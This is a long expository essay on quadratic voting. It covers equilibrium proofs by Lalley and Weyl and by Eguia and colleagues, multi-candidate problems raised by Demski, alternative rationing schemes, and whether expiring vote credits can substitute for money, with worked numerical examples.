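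In Posner and Weyl's example, a town votes on a park whose mild opponents outnumber its keen supporters. If residents have expiring credits and only this election to spend them on, the opponents have no reason to save theirs, so the park loses. It would also lose in a town a thousand times the size. A smaller budget would give everybody fewer votes without changing the result. The money version works in large groups because people who care little buy few votes.

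The result that Georgescu and colleagues rely on comes from an earlier version of *Efficiency in Collective Decision-Making via Quadratic Transfers*, by Eguia, Immorlica and colleagues (2023). The voters in that paper have limited budgets, but they pay by transferring wealth to the rest of the group and keep whatever they don't spend, so their budgets aren't a stock that they must use or lose.

Georgescu and colleagues also prove that quadratic voting protects minorities, with or without a fixed budget, in the sense that an option most voters rank first isn't guaranteed to win. Their proof is an example in which two people cast one vote each for one option and a third person casts three votes for the other. A fixed budget of 9 credits or more allows these ballots. But if this were the only decision, the two people in the majority would have no reason to stop at one vote.

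Their main results about strategy show that a computer can check in a reasonable time whether a given set of ballots is an equilibrium. These results don't establish whether the equilibrium is efficient.

### Other ways to ration influence

In 2007 the economists Matthew Jackson and Hugo Sonnenschein published a proof that budgets spread over many decisions can work when people are strategic, but with a different kind of budget. Theirs limits how often a person may claim to feel strongly, and uses no credits or price.

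Suppose two people face 100 separate decisions. On each one, each person is equally likely to feel strongly or mildly, and equally likely to be for or against. If they faced only one decision and disagreed, both would claim to feel strongly. Now suppose each must mark exactly 50 of the 100 decisions as strong. When they disagree, the person who marked the decision as strong wins, and a coin toss settles it if their marks match. Marking a minor matter as strong leaves one mark fewer for something important, so each person does best to mark the decisions they care about most.

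Someone who feels strongly about 53 of the decisions but may mark only 50 as strong has to mark three of them as mild. As the number of decisions grows, the share of these forced errors shrinks towards zero. Jackson and Sonnenschein proved that the outcomes then approach those the group would reach if everyone were honest. People don't have to know each other's preferences, and someone who is as truthful as the quota allows can count on doing about as well as under full honesty, whatever the others do.

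Jackson and Sonnenschein's theorem is the kind of result that is missing for quadratic credits, but it requires the decisions to be unrelated and similar in kind. The organizer must also know in advance how often each person feels strongly, and can then allow a larger quota to someone who usually has more at stake. Quadratic voting with equal credits requires no such knowledge, but it treats the person whose house is in the way the same as everyone else. The theorem therefore supports the general idea that rationing over many decisions reveals priorities, but not quadratic pricing in particular.

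Qualitative voting, a method proposed by the political economist Rafael Hortala-Vallve, is closer to quadratic credits. Each voter gets a stock of votes to divide freely among a list of yes-or-no issues, and each extra vote on an issue always uses one vote from the stock. If two people disagree about two issues and each cares more about a different one, each can put more votes on that issue and win it, whereas majority rule would produce two ties. Hortala-Vallve showed that the method improves on majority rule for groups of two or three voters deciding two issues.

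Qualitative voting has a weakness in large groups, where each person takes the odds of swaying each issue as given. Because votes can be moved between issues one for one, voters tend to put them all on a single issue. If two issues are equally close, a voter who values them at 30 and 40 puts everything on the second, and so does a voter who values them at 1 and 40. Under quadratic voting with 100 credits, the first voter would cast 6 votes on the first issue and 8 on the second, while the other would cast a quarter of a vote and just under 10.

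## What has been proved for one yes-or-no decision paid for in money

The derivation of v = pu takes marginal pivotality as given. But the chance of a close result depends on how many votes people buy, which in turn depends on that chance, so an equilibrium proof has to find purchases and beliefs that are consistent with each other. Lalley and Weyl's 2014 proof does this, and in most large electorates the resulting beliefs about pivotality differ greatly between voters, because a rare voter can be thousands of times more pivotal than everyone else.

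### What the proof assumes

The election that Lalley and Weyl analyze has these features:

1. There are two outcomes, and people can buy any fraction of a vote for either.
2. Each person's value is a random draw from the same distribution, and the draws are independent.
3. The distribution has a lowest and a highest possible value, on opposite sides of zero, and no range of values in between is especially rare.
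4. Everyone knows the distribution and their own value. Values are private, meaning that learning what others know or want wouldn't change a voter's own value.
5. Voters care about their expected gain in money, and each dollar is worth the same to them however many they have. Their refund doesn't depend on their own purchases.
6. Two voters with the same value buy the same number of votes.
7. Near a tie, the outcome shifts gradually from one side to the other instead of flipping.
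8. The electorate is large. How large it has to be depends on the distribution, and the theorems give no number.

The model assumes that people's values are independent, which rules out events such as a scandal that shifts many people's values at once. It also assumes that no groups plan their purchases together. Weyl (2015), in *The Robustness of Quadratic Voting*, estimates that two colluders can sometimes be enough to spoil the result.

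The fourth assumption is odd when the average value isn't zero. In a large electorate, anyone who knew the distribution could be almost certain which side has the larger total value, and could announce the efficient outcome without a vote. Quadratic voting is useful in this model because the organizer doesn't have to know what the voters know.

The seventh assumption is mostly there to make the mathematics work. Ordinarily the larger total wins outright. Lalley and Weyl instead use a function Ψ(V) of the vote total V, which equals −1 for a clear defeat and +1 for a clear win and rises smoothly in a band around zero. The band extends less than 0.71 votes either side of zero, with the currency scaled so that the most extreme half-value on each side is at least 1. They suggest that the smooth transition could represent the uncertainty of a disputed count, as in the 2000 US presidential election,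 or a partial victory.

A voter with half-value u then chooses v to make the expected value of

uΨ(V) − v²

as large as possible. This is the earlier problem with the fixed p removed, because the chance of winning now comes from what everyone else does. At the best choice,

v = p(v)u,

where p(v) is the marginal pivotality for someone who has already bought v votes. The only difference from the simple derivation is that p depends on v. Someone who buys a hundredth of a vote has hardly moved the total and sees about the same chance of a close result as someone who buys nothing. Someone who buys three votes may have created the close result.

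At least one equilibrium of this kind, called a *Bayes-Nash equilibrium*, exists whenever there are two or more voters. Nobody has proved that there is only one, so the theorems cover every such equilibrium.

Lalley and Weyl start with almost no information about what such an equilibrium looks like, and first show that people with higher values always buy more votes. They then compare two voters with unexceptional values, say +3 and +4. Replacing one with the other barely changes an electorate of ten thousand, so a close result is about equally likely in both cases, and the two voters face nearly the same p. This comparison works except for people whose values are extremely close to the highest or lowest possible value. If purchases jump at some value, it lies in one of those two narrow ranges, and the jump takes a voter to a purchase above some minimum size that doesn't shrink as the electorate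 grows. Whether anyone in those ranges makes a large purchase depends on the average value.

### When the average value is zero

When the average value is exactly zero, neither side has an advantage before the voters learn their values. Lalley and Weyl prove that in this case, if the electorate is big enough, nobody makes a large purchase and everyone buys votes in nearly the same proportion to their value. The percentage error shrinks to zero as the number of voters, N, grows, so price-taking is almost right in large electorates.

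Their theorem also gives the size of p, and a short calculation shows where it comes from. The vote total is the sum of many small independent purchases, so it follows a bell curve centered near zero. Let σ be the standard deviation of the half-values, a measure of how widely they spread. If everyone buys pu votes, the standard deviation of the other voters' total is pσ√(N − 1). Marginal pivotality is the height of the bell curve at zero, which is 1 divided by √(2π) times that standard deviation. So p has to satisfy

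p = 1 / (√(2π) × pσ√(N − 1)),

which gives

p(N) = 1 / √(σ√(2π(N − 1))).

(The formula in Lalley and Weyl's 2015 draft makes purchases about 1.4 times as large, which doesn't agree with the last step of the 2014 proof.)

With 10,001 voters whose values have a standard deviation of 1, the half-values have a standard deviation of 0.5. The square root of 2π × 10,000 is about 251, and multiplying that by 0.5 gives about 125. The square root of 125 is about 11.2, so p is about 1/11.2, or 0.089. A voter with a value of 1 has a half-value of 0.5, so they buy about 0.045 votes and pay about 0.002 units.

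The vote total in this election has a standard deviation of about 4.5 votes, a hundred times what that voter buys. No one tries to buy the result because the total is so spread out that nobody can tell how many votes would be enough, and each extra vote adds only a small chance of winning. Buying the result gets harder as the electorate grows. With sixteen times as many voters, each person buys half as many votes and pays a quarter as much, but the spread of the total doubles.

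Voters buy votes nearly in proportion to their values, so the vote total has the same sign as the sum of values unless that sum is close to zero. In that case the wrong side can win, but little total value is lost.

Even a slight shift in the distribution moves the average away from exactly zero. Lalley and Weyl think an average of zero may still be common in politics, because candidates and sponsors of ballot measures who compete for support may end up with proposals on which the two sides are evenly matched.

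### When the average value is not zero

If the average value is positive, the supporters in a large electorate almost certainly have more at stake in total than the opponents, and everyone knows it. If a tie seems impossible, nobody has a reason to buy votes. But then a single determined opponent can win by spending almost nothing.

As an example of where this settles, suppose 10,001 voters have values spread evenly from −10 to +30, so the average is +10 and the proposal's net value is about 100,000. To keep the arithmetic simple, the example ignores the band around a tie and assumes the side with more votes wins outright.

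Suppose the vote total, before any big purchases, is usually about +2. An opponent who would pay 10 units to stop the proposal could do it by buying slightly more than 2 votes for a little over 4 units. About 1,500 others who value stopping it at more than 4 units could do the same, so the total couldn't stay at +2. Suppose instead the total is usually about +4. Reversing it would cost 16 units, more than any opponent would pay, so no one would try. The result would never be close, and supporters would have no reason to buy the votes that make up the +4.

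The total therefore settles at the point where the most extreme opponent is almost indifferent between buying the election and giving up. In this example, that is the square root of 10, or about 3.16 votes. Lalley and Weyl prove that the total is close to a constant of this kind with a probability that approaches 1 as the electorate grows, and the constant doesn't depend on the number of voters. (If the band around a tie is wide enough, the total can settle at the edge of the band instead, and the efficient outcome still wins.)

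With 10,001 people and a vote total of 3.16, each person buys about 0.00003 votes per unit of value. Someone who would pay 30 units to see the proposal pass buys less than a thousandth of a vote and pays less than a millionth of a unit. If the values ran from −20 to +20 instead, with the same spread and an average of zero, everyone would buy more than 400 times as many votes per unit of value.

People still need a reason to buy even these tiny amounts. Chance variation in who the voters are can't provide one, because the sum of so many tiny purchases hardly varies. In the example, the sum's standard deviation is about 0.04, so a tie is more than 80 standard deviations from the mean.

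The reason is that there may be what Lalley and Weyl call an *extremist*, a person on the losing side whose value is so close to the limit that buying the whole election is worth the price. In the example, an extremist buys about 3.16 votes and pays about 10 units. An opponent whose value is very slightly less extreme buys about 0.0003 votes. Nobody buys an amount in between, because someone who bought two votes would pay 4 units and still lose. Lalley and Weyl call everyone else a *moderate*, including people with strong views on the winning side, who can rely on the other supporters.

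### Why the extremist becomes rarer as the electorate grows

The rule v = p(v)u also determines how often extremists appear. The total must stay at about 3.16 however many voters there are, so each moderate's purchase, and therefore each moderate's p, must shrink in proportion to 1/N. With 10,001 voters, a moderate's p is about 0.00006. The extremist, who has a half-value of 5 and buys 3.16 votes, has a p of about 0.63.

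A moderate's vote can matter only if an extremist has made the result close. When an extremist exists, a moderate's extra bit of voting weight is about as likely to tip the result as the extremist's own. The chance that an extremist exists is therefore the moderates' p divided by the extremist's, which is 0.00006 divided by 0.63, or about one in ten thousand. If the electorate doubles, the moderates' p halves and the extremist's stays the same, so the chance of an extremist also halves.

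| Number of voters | Votes bought by a supporter with a value of +30 | Votes bought by an extremist | Chance that there is an extremist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 0.094 | 3.16 | about 1 in 100 |
| 10,001 | 0.00095 | 3.16 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000,001 | 0.0000095 | 3.16 | about 1 in 1,000,000 |

If extremists were more common than this, results would often be close, and the moderates would buy more votes. The total would rise until extremism was no longer worthwhile. If extremists were rarer, the moderates would buy fewer votes, the total would fall, and more opponents would find it worthwhile to buy the election.

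The extremist's marginal pivotality is about ten thousand times a moderate's. Price-taking therefore fails, and adding voters doesn't fix this, because the gap grows with the electorate. Without this failure, no one else would have a reason to buy votes. Lalley and Weyl prove efficiency without relying on price-taking. With N voters, an extremist exists with probability of order 1/N, and when one does, the wrong side will probably win. In nearly all other cases, the moderates' purchases are proportional to their values and the right side wins.

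The equilibrium requires voters to be very precise. With 10,001 voters, each has about a one in a hundred million chance of being an extremist, which in the example means having a value within 0.0000004 of −10. Voters must know the exact lower limit of the distribution, and moderates must think it worthwhile to buy less than a thousandth of a vote because of a one in ten thousand chance that there is an extremist. The theorem would not cover a scheme with a minimum purchase of a tenth of a vote, and at those odds no moderate would buy even that much.

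### Where the proof stops

Lalley and Weyl measure waste by *expected inefficiency*, which is 0 percent if the right side always wins, 50 percent if a coin toss decides, and 100 percent if the wrong side always wins. They prove that expected inefficiency falls to zero in every symmetric equilibrium as the electorate grows, whatever the voters' average value.

How quickly inefficiency falls is less settled. If the average value isn't zero, they proved that expected inefficiency falls in proportion to 1/N, as the rarity of extremists suggests. If the average is zero, the 1/N rate is a conjecture in both the 2015 draft and the 2018 version of the equilibrium paper.

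Summaries tend to omit this distinction. In the abstract of a working paper for the University of Chicago, Lalley and Weyl write that waste decays "generically" as 1/N, which excludes the zero-average case. The abstract of the 2014 paper leaves out "generically" and gives the 1/N rate for any equilibrium. The conjecture may well be true, and convergence itself isn't in doubt, but the missing proof concerns evenly matched contests, where the outcome depends most on the vote.

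The band around a tie is a more awkward gap, since in real elections the larger total wins outright. Lalley and Weyl expected their results to hold for a sharp threshold too but couldn't prove it. In a footnote to the 2018 version, they state that the results have no direct implications for the yes-or-no model with a sharp threshold, or for Hylland and Zeckhauser's artificial-currency scheme. By their own account, then, the theorem doesn't prove that voting with credits works.

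There are good reasons to expect the same pattern with a sharp threshold. The example with values from −10 to +30 used one, and what keeps the total near 3.16 doesn't depend on smoothing. Weyl also uses a sharp threshold to study how well quadratic voting holds up under other conditions, and describes the same moderates and extremists. He says none of his results there are fully proved. He calls a result a "claim" if he is at least 90 percent sure of it and a "conjecture" if he is about 75 percent sure.

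Lalley and Weyl also left open whether there are equilibria in which people with the same value buy different numbers of votes. They doubted that this could matter much when each voter is such a small part of the electorate.

Limits on the distribution of values may be the most important restriction in practice. In the example, the total settles at 3.16 because everyone knows that no opponent would pay more than 10 units. Without an upper limit, a more extreme opponent is always possible, and extremists turn up more often. Lalley and Weyl report Weyl's estimate for distributions with a *fat tail*, in which very large values are rare but not vanishingly rare. If the chance of a value above x falls in proportion to 1/x^a, the estimate is that inefficiency falls in proportion to 1/N^((a − 1)/(a + 1)), at least when the average value isn't zero.

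They consider a = 3 a reasonable approximation for US incomes, and how much people will pay depends partly on how much money they have. At a = 3 the rate is 1/√N, so going from ten thousand voters to a million cuts the waste by a factor of ten, instead of the factor of a hundred at a 1/N rate. On Weyl's figures, the waste is still several percentage points in populations of many thousands and becomes negligible only in the millions. This calculation is heuristic, like most of the work on speed, but it suggests that the 1/N rate is too optimistic for a town that votes with money.

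### Small electorates

A theorem about large electorates doesn't show how efficient quadratic voting is in a committee of twelve. Weyl estimated in 2015 how quickly the inefficiency disappears as the electorate grows, in work he later developed with Bharat Chandar. Lalley and Weyl report the main figures.

When the average value is zero, Weyl estimates expected inefficiency as the square of the distribution's *skewness* divided by 16(N − 1). Skewness measures how lopsided a distribution is, as when a few people care intensely on one side and many care mildly on the other. It is zero for a symmetric distribution.

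Weyl applied the formula to California's 2008 referendum on same-sex marriage. He had roughly estimated that the result left voters nearly $1,000 each worse off than they could have been. To get an average of zero, he adjusted the share of straight voters who supported same-sex marriage. The formula then gives an inefficiency of about 4.5 divided by N − 1, which is 4.5 percent for a community of 101 people and 0.0045 percent for a city of 100,001. All of this inefficiency comes from same-sex marriage losing too often, though under majority rule it would have lost almost every time.

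Without the adjustment, the average value isn't zero, and the waste comes from extremists. Weyl's formula for the waste in this case is the most extreme value on the losing side, divided by the average value and by N. For the voters with values from −10 to +30, this comes to one in ten thousand, the same as the chance of an extremist. For the referendum, the waste is slightly more than twice that in the zero-average case, which would put it above 9 percent for 101 people.

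These formulas are approximations for large N. In more precise numerical calculations for electorates of moderate size, the waste was typically a half to a third of the predicted amount. On that basis, the 101-person community in the zero-average case would lose about 2 percent.

The formulas are almost useless below about 50 voters. For a group of 11, the zero-average formula gives an inefficiency of 45 percent, barely better than a coin toss. Weyl therefore computed equilibria directly for small electorates with a variety of distributions. None of his examples had an inefficiency above 4 percent, and most had much less, while majority rule was often highly inefficient.

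These examples are encouraging, but they don't establish a bound, so another distribution could do worse. The voters in these calculations also still know exactly which distribution they come from. Quadratic voting faces its strongest competition in small groups. Weyl acknowledges that, under the same assumptions, many older mechanisms are efficient even in small groups or approach efficiency faster. He and Lalley prefer quadratic voting because they expect it to hold up better when the assumptions fail, but an equilibrium theorem that relies on those assumptions can't show this.

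## Votes among three or more options

Lalley and Weyl proved their equilibrium result for a choice between two alternatives. Groups often choose among several candidates or plans, and the reasoning behind v = pu has problems when there are more than two options. Demski noticed this while working out how legislators would use an allowance of quadratic votes.

He objects that because p multiplies u in the formula, people buy almost no votes for an option they love but consider hopeless. This does no harm in a yes-or-no decision where people buy votes with money, as long as everyone agrees about the odds. With several options, each has its own p. If a group values one candidate at 800 units in total and another at 150, but a vote for the first is only a tenth as likely to matter, the first gets 80 votes for every 150 that go to the second.

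### Two newcomers nobody likes

Demski imagines a legislature that elects a prime minister from among its members. Two parties of equal size normally back their own leaders, and one leader wins narrowly. A moderate might suit everyone better, but members don't vote for one because they think the vote would be wasted, and it would be wasted as long as the others think the same.

Then two newcomers enter the race, both worse for every member than either party leader. People talk about them a lot, but nobody can tell how much support they have. Members start to fear the newcomer they dislike more, so they vote for the other newcomer. Each newcomer can draw votes from both parties, while a leader can draw them from only one, so a newcomer wins. Once members expect a race between the newcomers, nobody gains by voting for anyone else.

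Suppose there are 50 members in each party, with these values:

| Candidate | Value to each member of party A | Value to each member of party B | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 8 | 8 | 800 |
| Leader of A | 10 | 4 | 700 |
| Leader of B | 4 | 10 | 700 |
| Newcomer X | 3 | 0 | 150 |
| Newcomer Y | 0 | 2 | 100 |

If everyone expects a race between X and Y, party A's members buy votes for X in proportion to 3 and party B's members buy votes for Y in proportion to 2. X wins by 150 to 100, although the group would have been more than five times better off with the moderate. If everyone expects a race between the two leaders, the vote is a tie, and if they expect the moderate to face the leader of A, the moderate wins by 200 to 100. Members' values are the same in all three races, and the winner depends on which two candidates people think are in contention.

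The same thing happens under plurality rule, where each person votes for one candidate and the candidate with the most votes wins. Political scientists associate the pattern with Maurice Duverger, who wrote about it in 1951. Eguia and colleagues confirm that it also occurs under quadratic voting. If voters can divide purchased votes among several options but can't vote against any, they write, everyone has a reason to put all their votes on one of the two front runners. Any pair of options can become the front runners, so the efficient one may not be among them. Weyl co-wrote the paper, so the advocates and Demski agree on this point.

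### Charging people only when their votes count

One response is to leave the votes as they are and change who pays. In the discussion that Demski started, a commenter proposed refunding everyone who backed a losing option. Demski's rough calculation suggested that this could work. Someone who backs a long shot rarely gains anything from the votes and rarely pays for them. If an option's chance of tying for first place is proportional to its chance of winning, these odds cancel out in the voter's calculation.

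Smith (2013) had already proposed a similar rule. Each voter gives every candidate a score, and the highest average score wins. The voter then pays in proportion to the square of the gap between the scores they gave the top two finishers. Someone who scores the moderate at 8 and X at 3 pays for that gap of 5 only if those two finish on top. The chance of that happening multiplies both the expected payment for the gap and the expected benefit, so it cancels out, and the voter does best to score each candidate at the true dollar value they place on that candidate winning.

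Smith's argument assumes that voters are price-takers, that a three-way tie is too unlikely to matter, and that voters are never certain which two candidates will finish on top. If the legislators were sure that X and Y would finish on top, their scores for the other candidates would cost nothing and change nothing, so they would have no reason to score those candidates truthfully. Smith advised against using the rule in public elections.

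### Votes against, and a lottery

Eguia and colleagues keep the square price for every vote, whether or not it turns out to matter. Their rule, the *quadratic-transfers mechanism*, works like this:

1. Each person buys any number of votes, including fractions, for or against each option. Buying v votes on an option costs c × v² dollars, where the organizer sets c.
2. Each person's payment goes to the other voters in equal shares.
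3. The organizer adds up the votes on each option, counting votes against as negative, and draws the winner by lottery. The chance of an option with total T is proportional to e^T, where e is about 2.718.

Totals of 2, 1 and 0 give the three options chances of about 67, 24 and 9 percent. Only the gaps between totals matter, so totals of 12, 11 and 10 give the same chances. Each extra vote of lead multiplies the leader's odds by 2.718, so an option 10 votes ahead of a rival is more than 20,000 times as likely to win. With large totals, the lottery therefore nearly always picks the option with the most net votes.

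Write w(k) for what option k is worth to a voter, v(k) for the votes they buy on it, and q(k) for its chance of winning. The voter's payoff is

q(1)w(1) + q(2)w(2) + … − c(v(1)² + v(2)² + …) + refund.

The refund comes entirely from other people's payments, so voters can ignore it when they choose their votes. A little more weight on option k raises its chance and lowers the others' chances in proportion to their size. The gain works out at q(k) × (w(k) − W), where W is the voter's expected value from the lottery as a whole. The cost rises at a rate of 2c × v(k). Monroe and Waggoner (2024), in *Public Projects with Preferences and Predictions*, set out the result:

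v(k) = q(k) × (w(k) − W) / 2c

People vote for options they value above the lottery's average and against options they value below it. Demski's distortion remains, because q(k) multiplies the votes, so options with little chance of winning get few of them. But q(k) is the same for everyone, so it shrinks the votes for and against an option by the same proportion. When the formula is summed over all voters, q(k) can make an option's total small but can't change its sign, so the total is positive exactly when the group as a whole values the option above the lottery's average.

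This rules out the race between the newcomers. Suppose X is in the lead. Each person's votes add up to zero across the options, so the leader's total must be positive, and X's value of 150 must be above the lottery's average. Only Y is worth less than X, so the average can be below 150 only if Y is likely enough to win. But the group values Y below the average and the moderate above it, so Y's total is negative and the moderate's is positive. The moderate is therefore more likely to win than Y. Since the moderate is worth 650 more than X and Y is worth only 50 less, the average must be above 150, so X can't be in the lead.

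With c at 5, the formula gives the moderate about an 88 percent chance of winning in this legislature of 100. Members of party B can now vote against X as well as for Y, and members of party A can vote against Y, so each newcomer draws support from one party and opposition from the other.

Eguia and colleagues cite the economist Roger Myerson's 2002 work on rules under which voters choose from a fixed set of scores. Under such rules, negative votes remove the races between two bad options, but they leave equilibria in which several options each have a substantial chance of winning. The quadratic-transfers mechanism rules out those equilibria in large groups because voters can choose exactly how many votes to cast.

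### The theorem

Eguia and colleagues prove that as the group grows, the probability that the efficient option wins approaches one and each person's payment approaches zero. This holds for any number of options and in every equilibrium in which people with the same values follow the same strategy, even a random one. They also prove that at least one such equilibrium exists for every group size and every price c.

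The theorem makes the same assumptions about voters' values, knowledge and money as Lalley and Weyl's model, and adds two conditions. No two options can have the same average value, and for each option there must be some chance that a voter cares about it and hardly at all about the others. The first condition excludes evenly matched contests, which Lalley and Weyl covered for two options. Eguia and colleagues argue that when the averages are equal, the loss per person from choosing wrongly shrinks toward zero as the group grows.

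As in the two-option model, voters already know which option is almost certainly best. Eguia and colleagues argue that a vote is still necessary because anyone the group appointed to announce the best option could announce their own favorite instead.

Two distortions can keep the square price from producing an efficient result. The first is that buying votes changes the odds a voter faces, so people who buy different amounts face different odds. This distortion fades as the group grows, because everyone's purchases shrink towards zero and their odds become nearly identical. The second, which Demski identified, is that options with a better chance of winning attract more votes. It doesn't fade, and the proof has to work around it.

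With three options whose average values run from best to worst, the argument goes in steps:

- If the worst option doesn't win, the group gets something better, so the group's net vote on the worst option is negative.
- If the best option doesn't win, the group gets something worse, so the net vote on the best option is positive.
- The gap between the best option and the worst grows without limit as the group grows. The worst option's chance of winning becomes negligible next to the best option's chance.
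- The alternative to the middle option is now almost always the best one, so the group's net vote on the middle option can't stay positive. Only the best option is left to win.

Eguia and colleagues reach the same conclusion for four or more options, but they need a longer argument to show that the best option's lead over the others grows.

In Lalley and Weyl's model, using the example with values from −10 to +30, the supporters' lead stayed at about 3.16 votes however many people voted. Under the quadratic-transfers mechanism, the lead grows with the number of voters. With 10,001 such voters and c at 15, the supporters' option would lead by about 6.9 votes and win 99.9 percent of the time. With a hundred times as many voters, it would lead by about 11 votes.

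An opponent who spent 10 units in the smaller group could narrow the gap by little more than one vote, raising the losing side's chance from about 0.1 percent to 0.3 percent. Eguia and colleagues conclude that in a large group, no fixed number of voters can overturn the result with purchases they can afford.

The lottery makes this possible because an extra vote always helps a little, however far ahead an option is, so supporters keep buying. It is also the rule's biggest departure from an ordinary election. Like Lalley and Weyl's, the theorem doesn't cover a rule under which the option with the most net votes always wins. At the odds above, the lottery would pick the wrong option in about one election in a thousand even if nobody did anything unusual, which might be hard to explain to the public.

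### The compromise candidate

Eguia and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with 300 voters and three options. One type of voter values the options at 3, 2 and 0, and the other type values them at 0, 2 and 3. The middle option is a compromise that nobody likes best. If the group is evenly split, the compromise is worth 600 in total and each of the others is worth 450. The compromise is the efficient choice whenever there are between 101 and 199 voters of each type.

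When the two types are equally likely, the compromise wins in equilibrium with a probability above 96 percent. Under plurality rule, it never wins if everyone turns out and votes for their favorite, because it is nobody's favorite. Plurality voters who expected the compromise to be a front runner might vote for it instead, so 0 percent may understate its chances under plurality rule.

Monroe and Waggoner's formula shows how the compromise wins. With c at 1, it gives the compromise a 96.3 percent chance, in line with the published figure. Each voter buys these votes:

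| Option | Value to the voter | Votes bought by the voter | Total from 150 voters of each type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own favorite | 3 | 0.009 | −1.3 |
| Compromise | 2 | 0.009 | +2.6 |
| Other side's favorite | 0 | −0.018 | −1.3 |

Each side casts about twice as many votes against the other side's favorite as for its own, so both favorites end up with negative totals. Each voter casts about as many votes for their favorite as for the compromise, even though they value the favorite more, because the favorite is far less likely to win. Each voter spends about 0.0005 units.

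The example also works when voters are badly misinformed. If the two types are equally common but everyone believes that nearly all voters are of one type, the compromise still wins more than 57 percent of the time, even though voters believe that this type's favorite is the best choice for the group.

### Groups of a given size

*Quadratic voting with multiple alternatives*, by Eguia, Immorlica and colleagues (2019), is an earlier version of the work. Like the 2023 theorem, it dealt only with growing groups, although it assumed that voters knew one another's values exactly. Monroe and Waggoner wanted to combine voting with forecasts of a decision's effects on outsiders, and they worked out guarantees for finite groups along the way. They too assume that voters know one another's values, but they allow any set of values, however those values arose.

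Their measure is the total value that the group can expect from the lottery, as a share of the total value of the best option. With two options, this share is at least half, and it is also at least

1 − (2/S)^(2/5),

where S is the total value of the best option divided by the largest value any one person places on an option. S is a rough count of how many intensely interested people the group amounts to.

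| S | Guaranteed share of the best total |
|---|---|
| 10 | 50% |
| 100 | 79% |
| 10,000 | 97% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.5% |

Monroe and Waggoner also prove a bound based on the gap between the two options' totals. This bound approaches 100 percent more quickly when one option is clearly better. For the 10,001 voters with values from −10 to +30, it guarantees a share of 98.9 percent, while the formula gives about 99.9 percent. The guarantees are worst cases, so a typical group should do better.

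To get these figures, the organizer has to set c at half the largest value that anyone places on an option, and so has to know that value. At that price or a higher one, an equilibrium exists, and with two options there is only one. The theorem for growing groups holds at any price, so the organizer doesn't need to know the largest value.

With more than two options the guarantee is much weaker. For m options, Monroe and Waggoner prove only that the group gets at least 1/m of the best total, however many people vote. Choosing an option at random would guarantee the same, since it picks the best one with a chance of 1/m. For the 300 voters choosing among three options, the guarantee is a third of the best total, far below what they actually get.

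The vote formula shows why proving more is difficult. *A New Consensus Protocol*, an early summary of the rule by Eguia, Immorlica and colleagues, reports that the vote totals rank the options from most to least valued. The formula implies this for options worth less than the lottery's average. If the worse of two such options had the higher total, it would be more likely to win and would therefore draw more votes against it, which contradicts its higher total.

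When two options are both worth more than the average, the worse one can attract more votes if it is more likely to win, and this could keep it in the lead. The theorem rules this out in large groups that meet its conditions. Monroe and Waggoner leave open whether a finite group with many options could get stuck with a result far from the best, perhaps even when S is very large.

### Where Eguia and colleagues would use it

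Eguia and colleagues acknowledge that their result can fail in small groups, when voters' preferences are correlated, and when voters collude. They add that it can also fail when voters' beliefs about other people are correlated with their own preferences.

The paper calls the theorem basic research and does not recommend the mechanism for democratic elections, mainly because richer people will pay more for the same outcome. It considers the mechanism more relevant to large groups whose members value money about equally, such as shareholders or the 300,000 firms that belong to the US Chamber of Commerce.

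A city that gives residents expiring credits to spend on five candidates for mayor can't rely on the efficiency theorem either. The proof depends on each person's vote purchases shrinking towards zero as the group grows, but people with expiring credits have no reason to buy fewer votes in a larger group.

With two options and 100 expiring credits, each voter would do best to spend 50 credits for one option and 50 against the other. This gives 7.07 votes each way, enough for one ballot to change the odds between the options by a factor of more than a million. Since everyone would cast a ballot of this size, the result would again be close to majority rule.

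## Whether vote credits can stand in for money

The equilibrium proofs cover voters who pay in dollars, so they apply to voting with credits only if a credit behaves like a dollar. Georgescu and colleagues describe each credit as replacing one unit of money. Lalley and Weyl base the substitution on continuation value, arguing that a saved credit keeps about the same value to the voter when many small decisions are still to come.

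Lalley and Weyl assume that the effect of one vote purchase on a voter's credit budget can be ignored, as economists routinely assume for small purchases in ordinary markets. They don't work out how many decisions the credits must cover for this to hold.

### What a saved credit is worth

The fixed-budget formula gives an idea of how many. Suppose a voter has B credits for a list of yes-or-no decisions and treats the odds as given. Let A stand for the square root in that formula's denominator,

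A = √(p(1)²u(1)² + p(2)²u(2)² + …),

which grows with the number of decisions the voter cares about and with how much they care. Dividing the credits in the best way brings an expected gain of 2A√B, so one more credit is worth

A / √B.

A credit is worth less to someone who has more of them. A voter who spends 1 percent of their credits on today's decision raises the value of each remaining credit by about 0.5 percent, so that value stays nearly constant. A voter who spends three-quarters of their credits doubles the value of each one left. Economists call this an *income effect*, a change in what people will pay caused by a change in how much they have left. Quasi-linear preferences rule out income effects by assumption.

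### Ten questions and a thousand votes

Suppose a city holds a one-day ballot of ten questions and gives each voter 100 credits. A legislature takes 1,000 votes in its term and gives each member 10,000 credits, which members can save until the term ends. All the decisions are equally close. Both provide ten credits per decision, so a person who cares equally about everything casts 3.2 votes on each. The table shows how many votes a person casts on one question that matters more to them than each of the others.

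| How much the question matters, compared with each of the others | Votes on the ten-question ballot | Votes in the legislature | Votes if credits had a steady value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Twice as much | 5.5 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| Five times as much | 8.6 | 15.6 | 15.8 |
| Ten times as much | 9.6 | 30.2 | 31.6 |

Credits behave almost exactly like money in the legislature, but on the one-day ballot they do so only for people with mild preferences. Someone who cares ten times as much about one question as about each of the others spends 92 of their 100 credits on it, but casts only 12 percent more votes on it than someone who cares five times as much.

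This can change the result. Suppose ten people support a proposal that matters ten times as much to them as any other question. Fifteen people oppose it, and it matters five times as much to them as any other question. Everyone cares equally about the other questions. The proposal should pass, because passing it is worth 100 units of value to its supporters and defeating it is worth 75 to its opponents. It passes in the legislature by 302 votes to 234, but fails on the one-day ballot by 96 to 129.

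Posner and Weyl wrote in 2017 that when a currency covers only a narrow set of decisions, income effects become "extremely strong", because each decision uses up much of the currency. They were arguing against running the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism on credits. Under quadratic voting, people know their payments in advance and can plan, but the last credit still isn't worth the same as the first, and the efficiency argument requires it to be.

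The legislature's long list of decisions is also not enough by itself to keep the value of a credit steady. If one of the thousand decisions, such as whether to go to war, matters fifty times as much to a member as each of the others, the member casts 85 votes on it instead of the 158 that a steady credit value would imply. That one decision uses 71 percent of the member's credits for the term.

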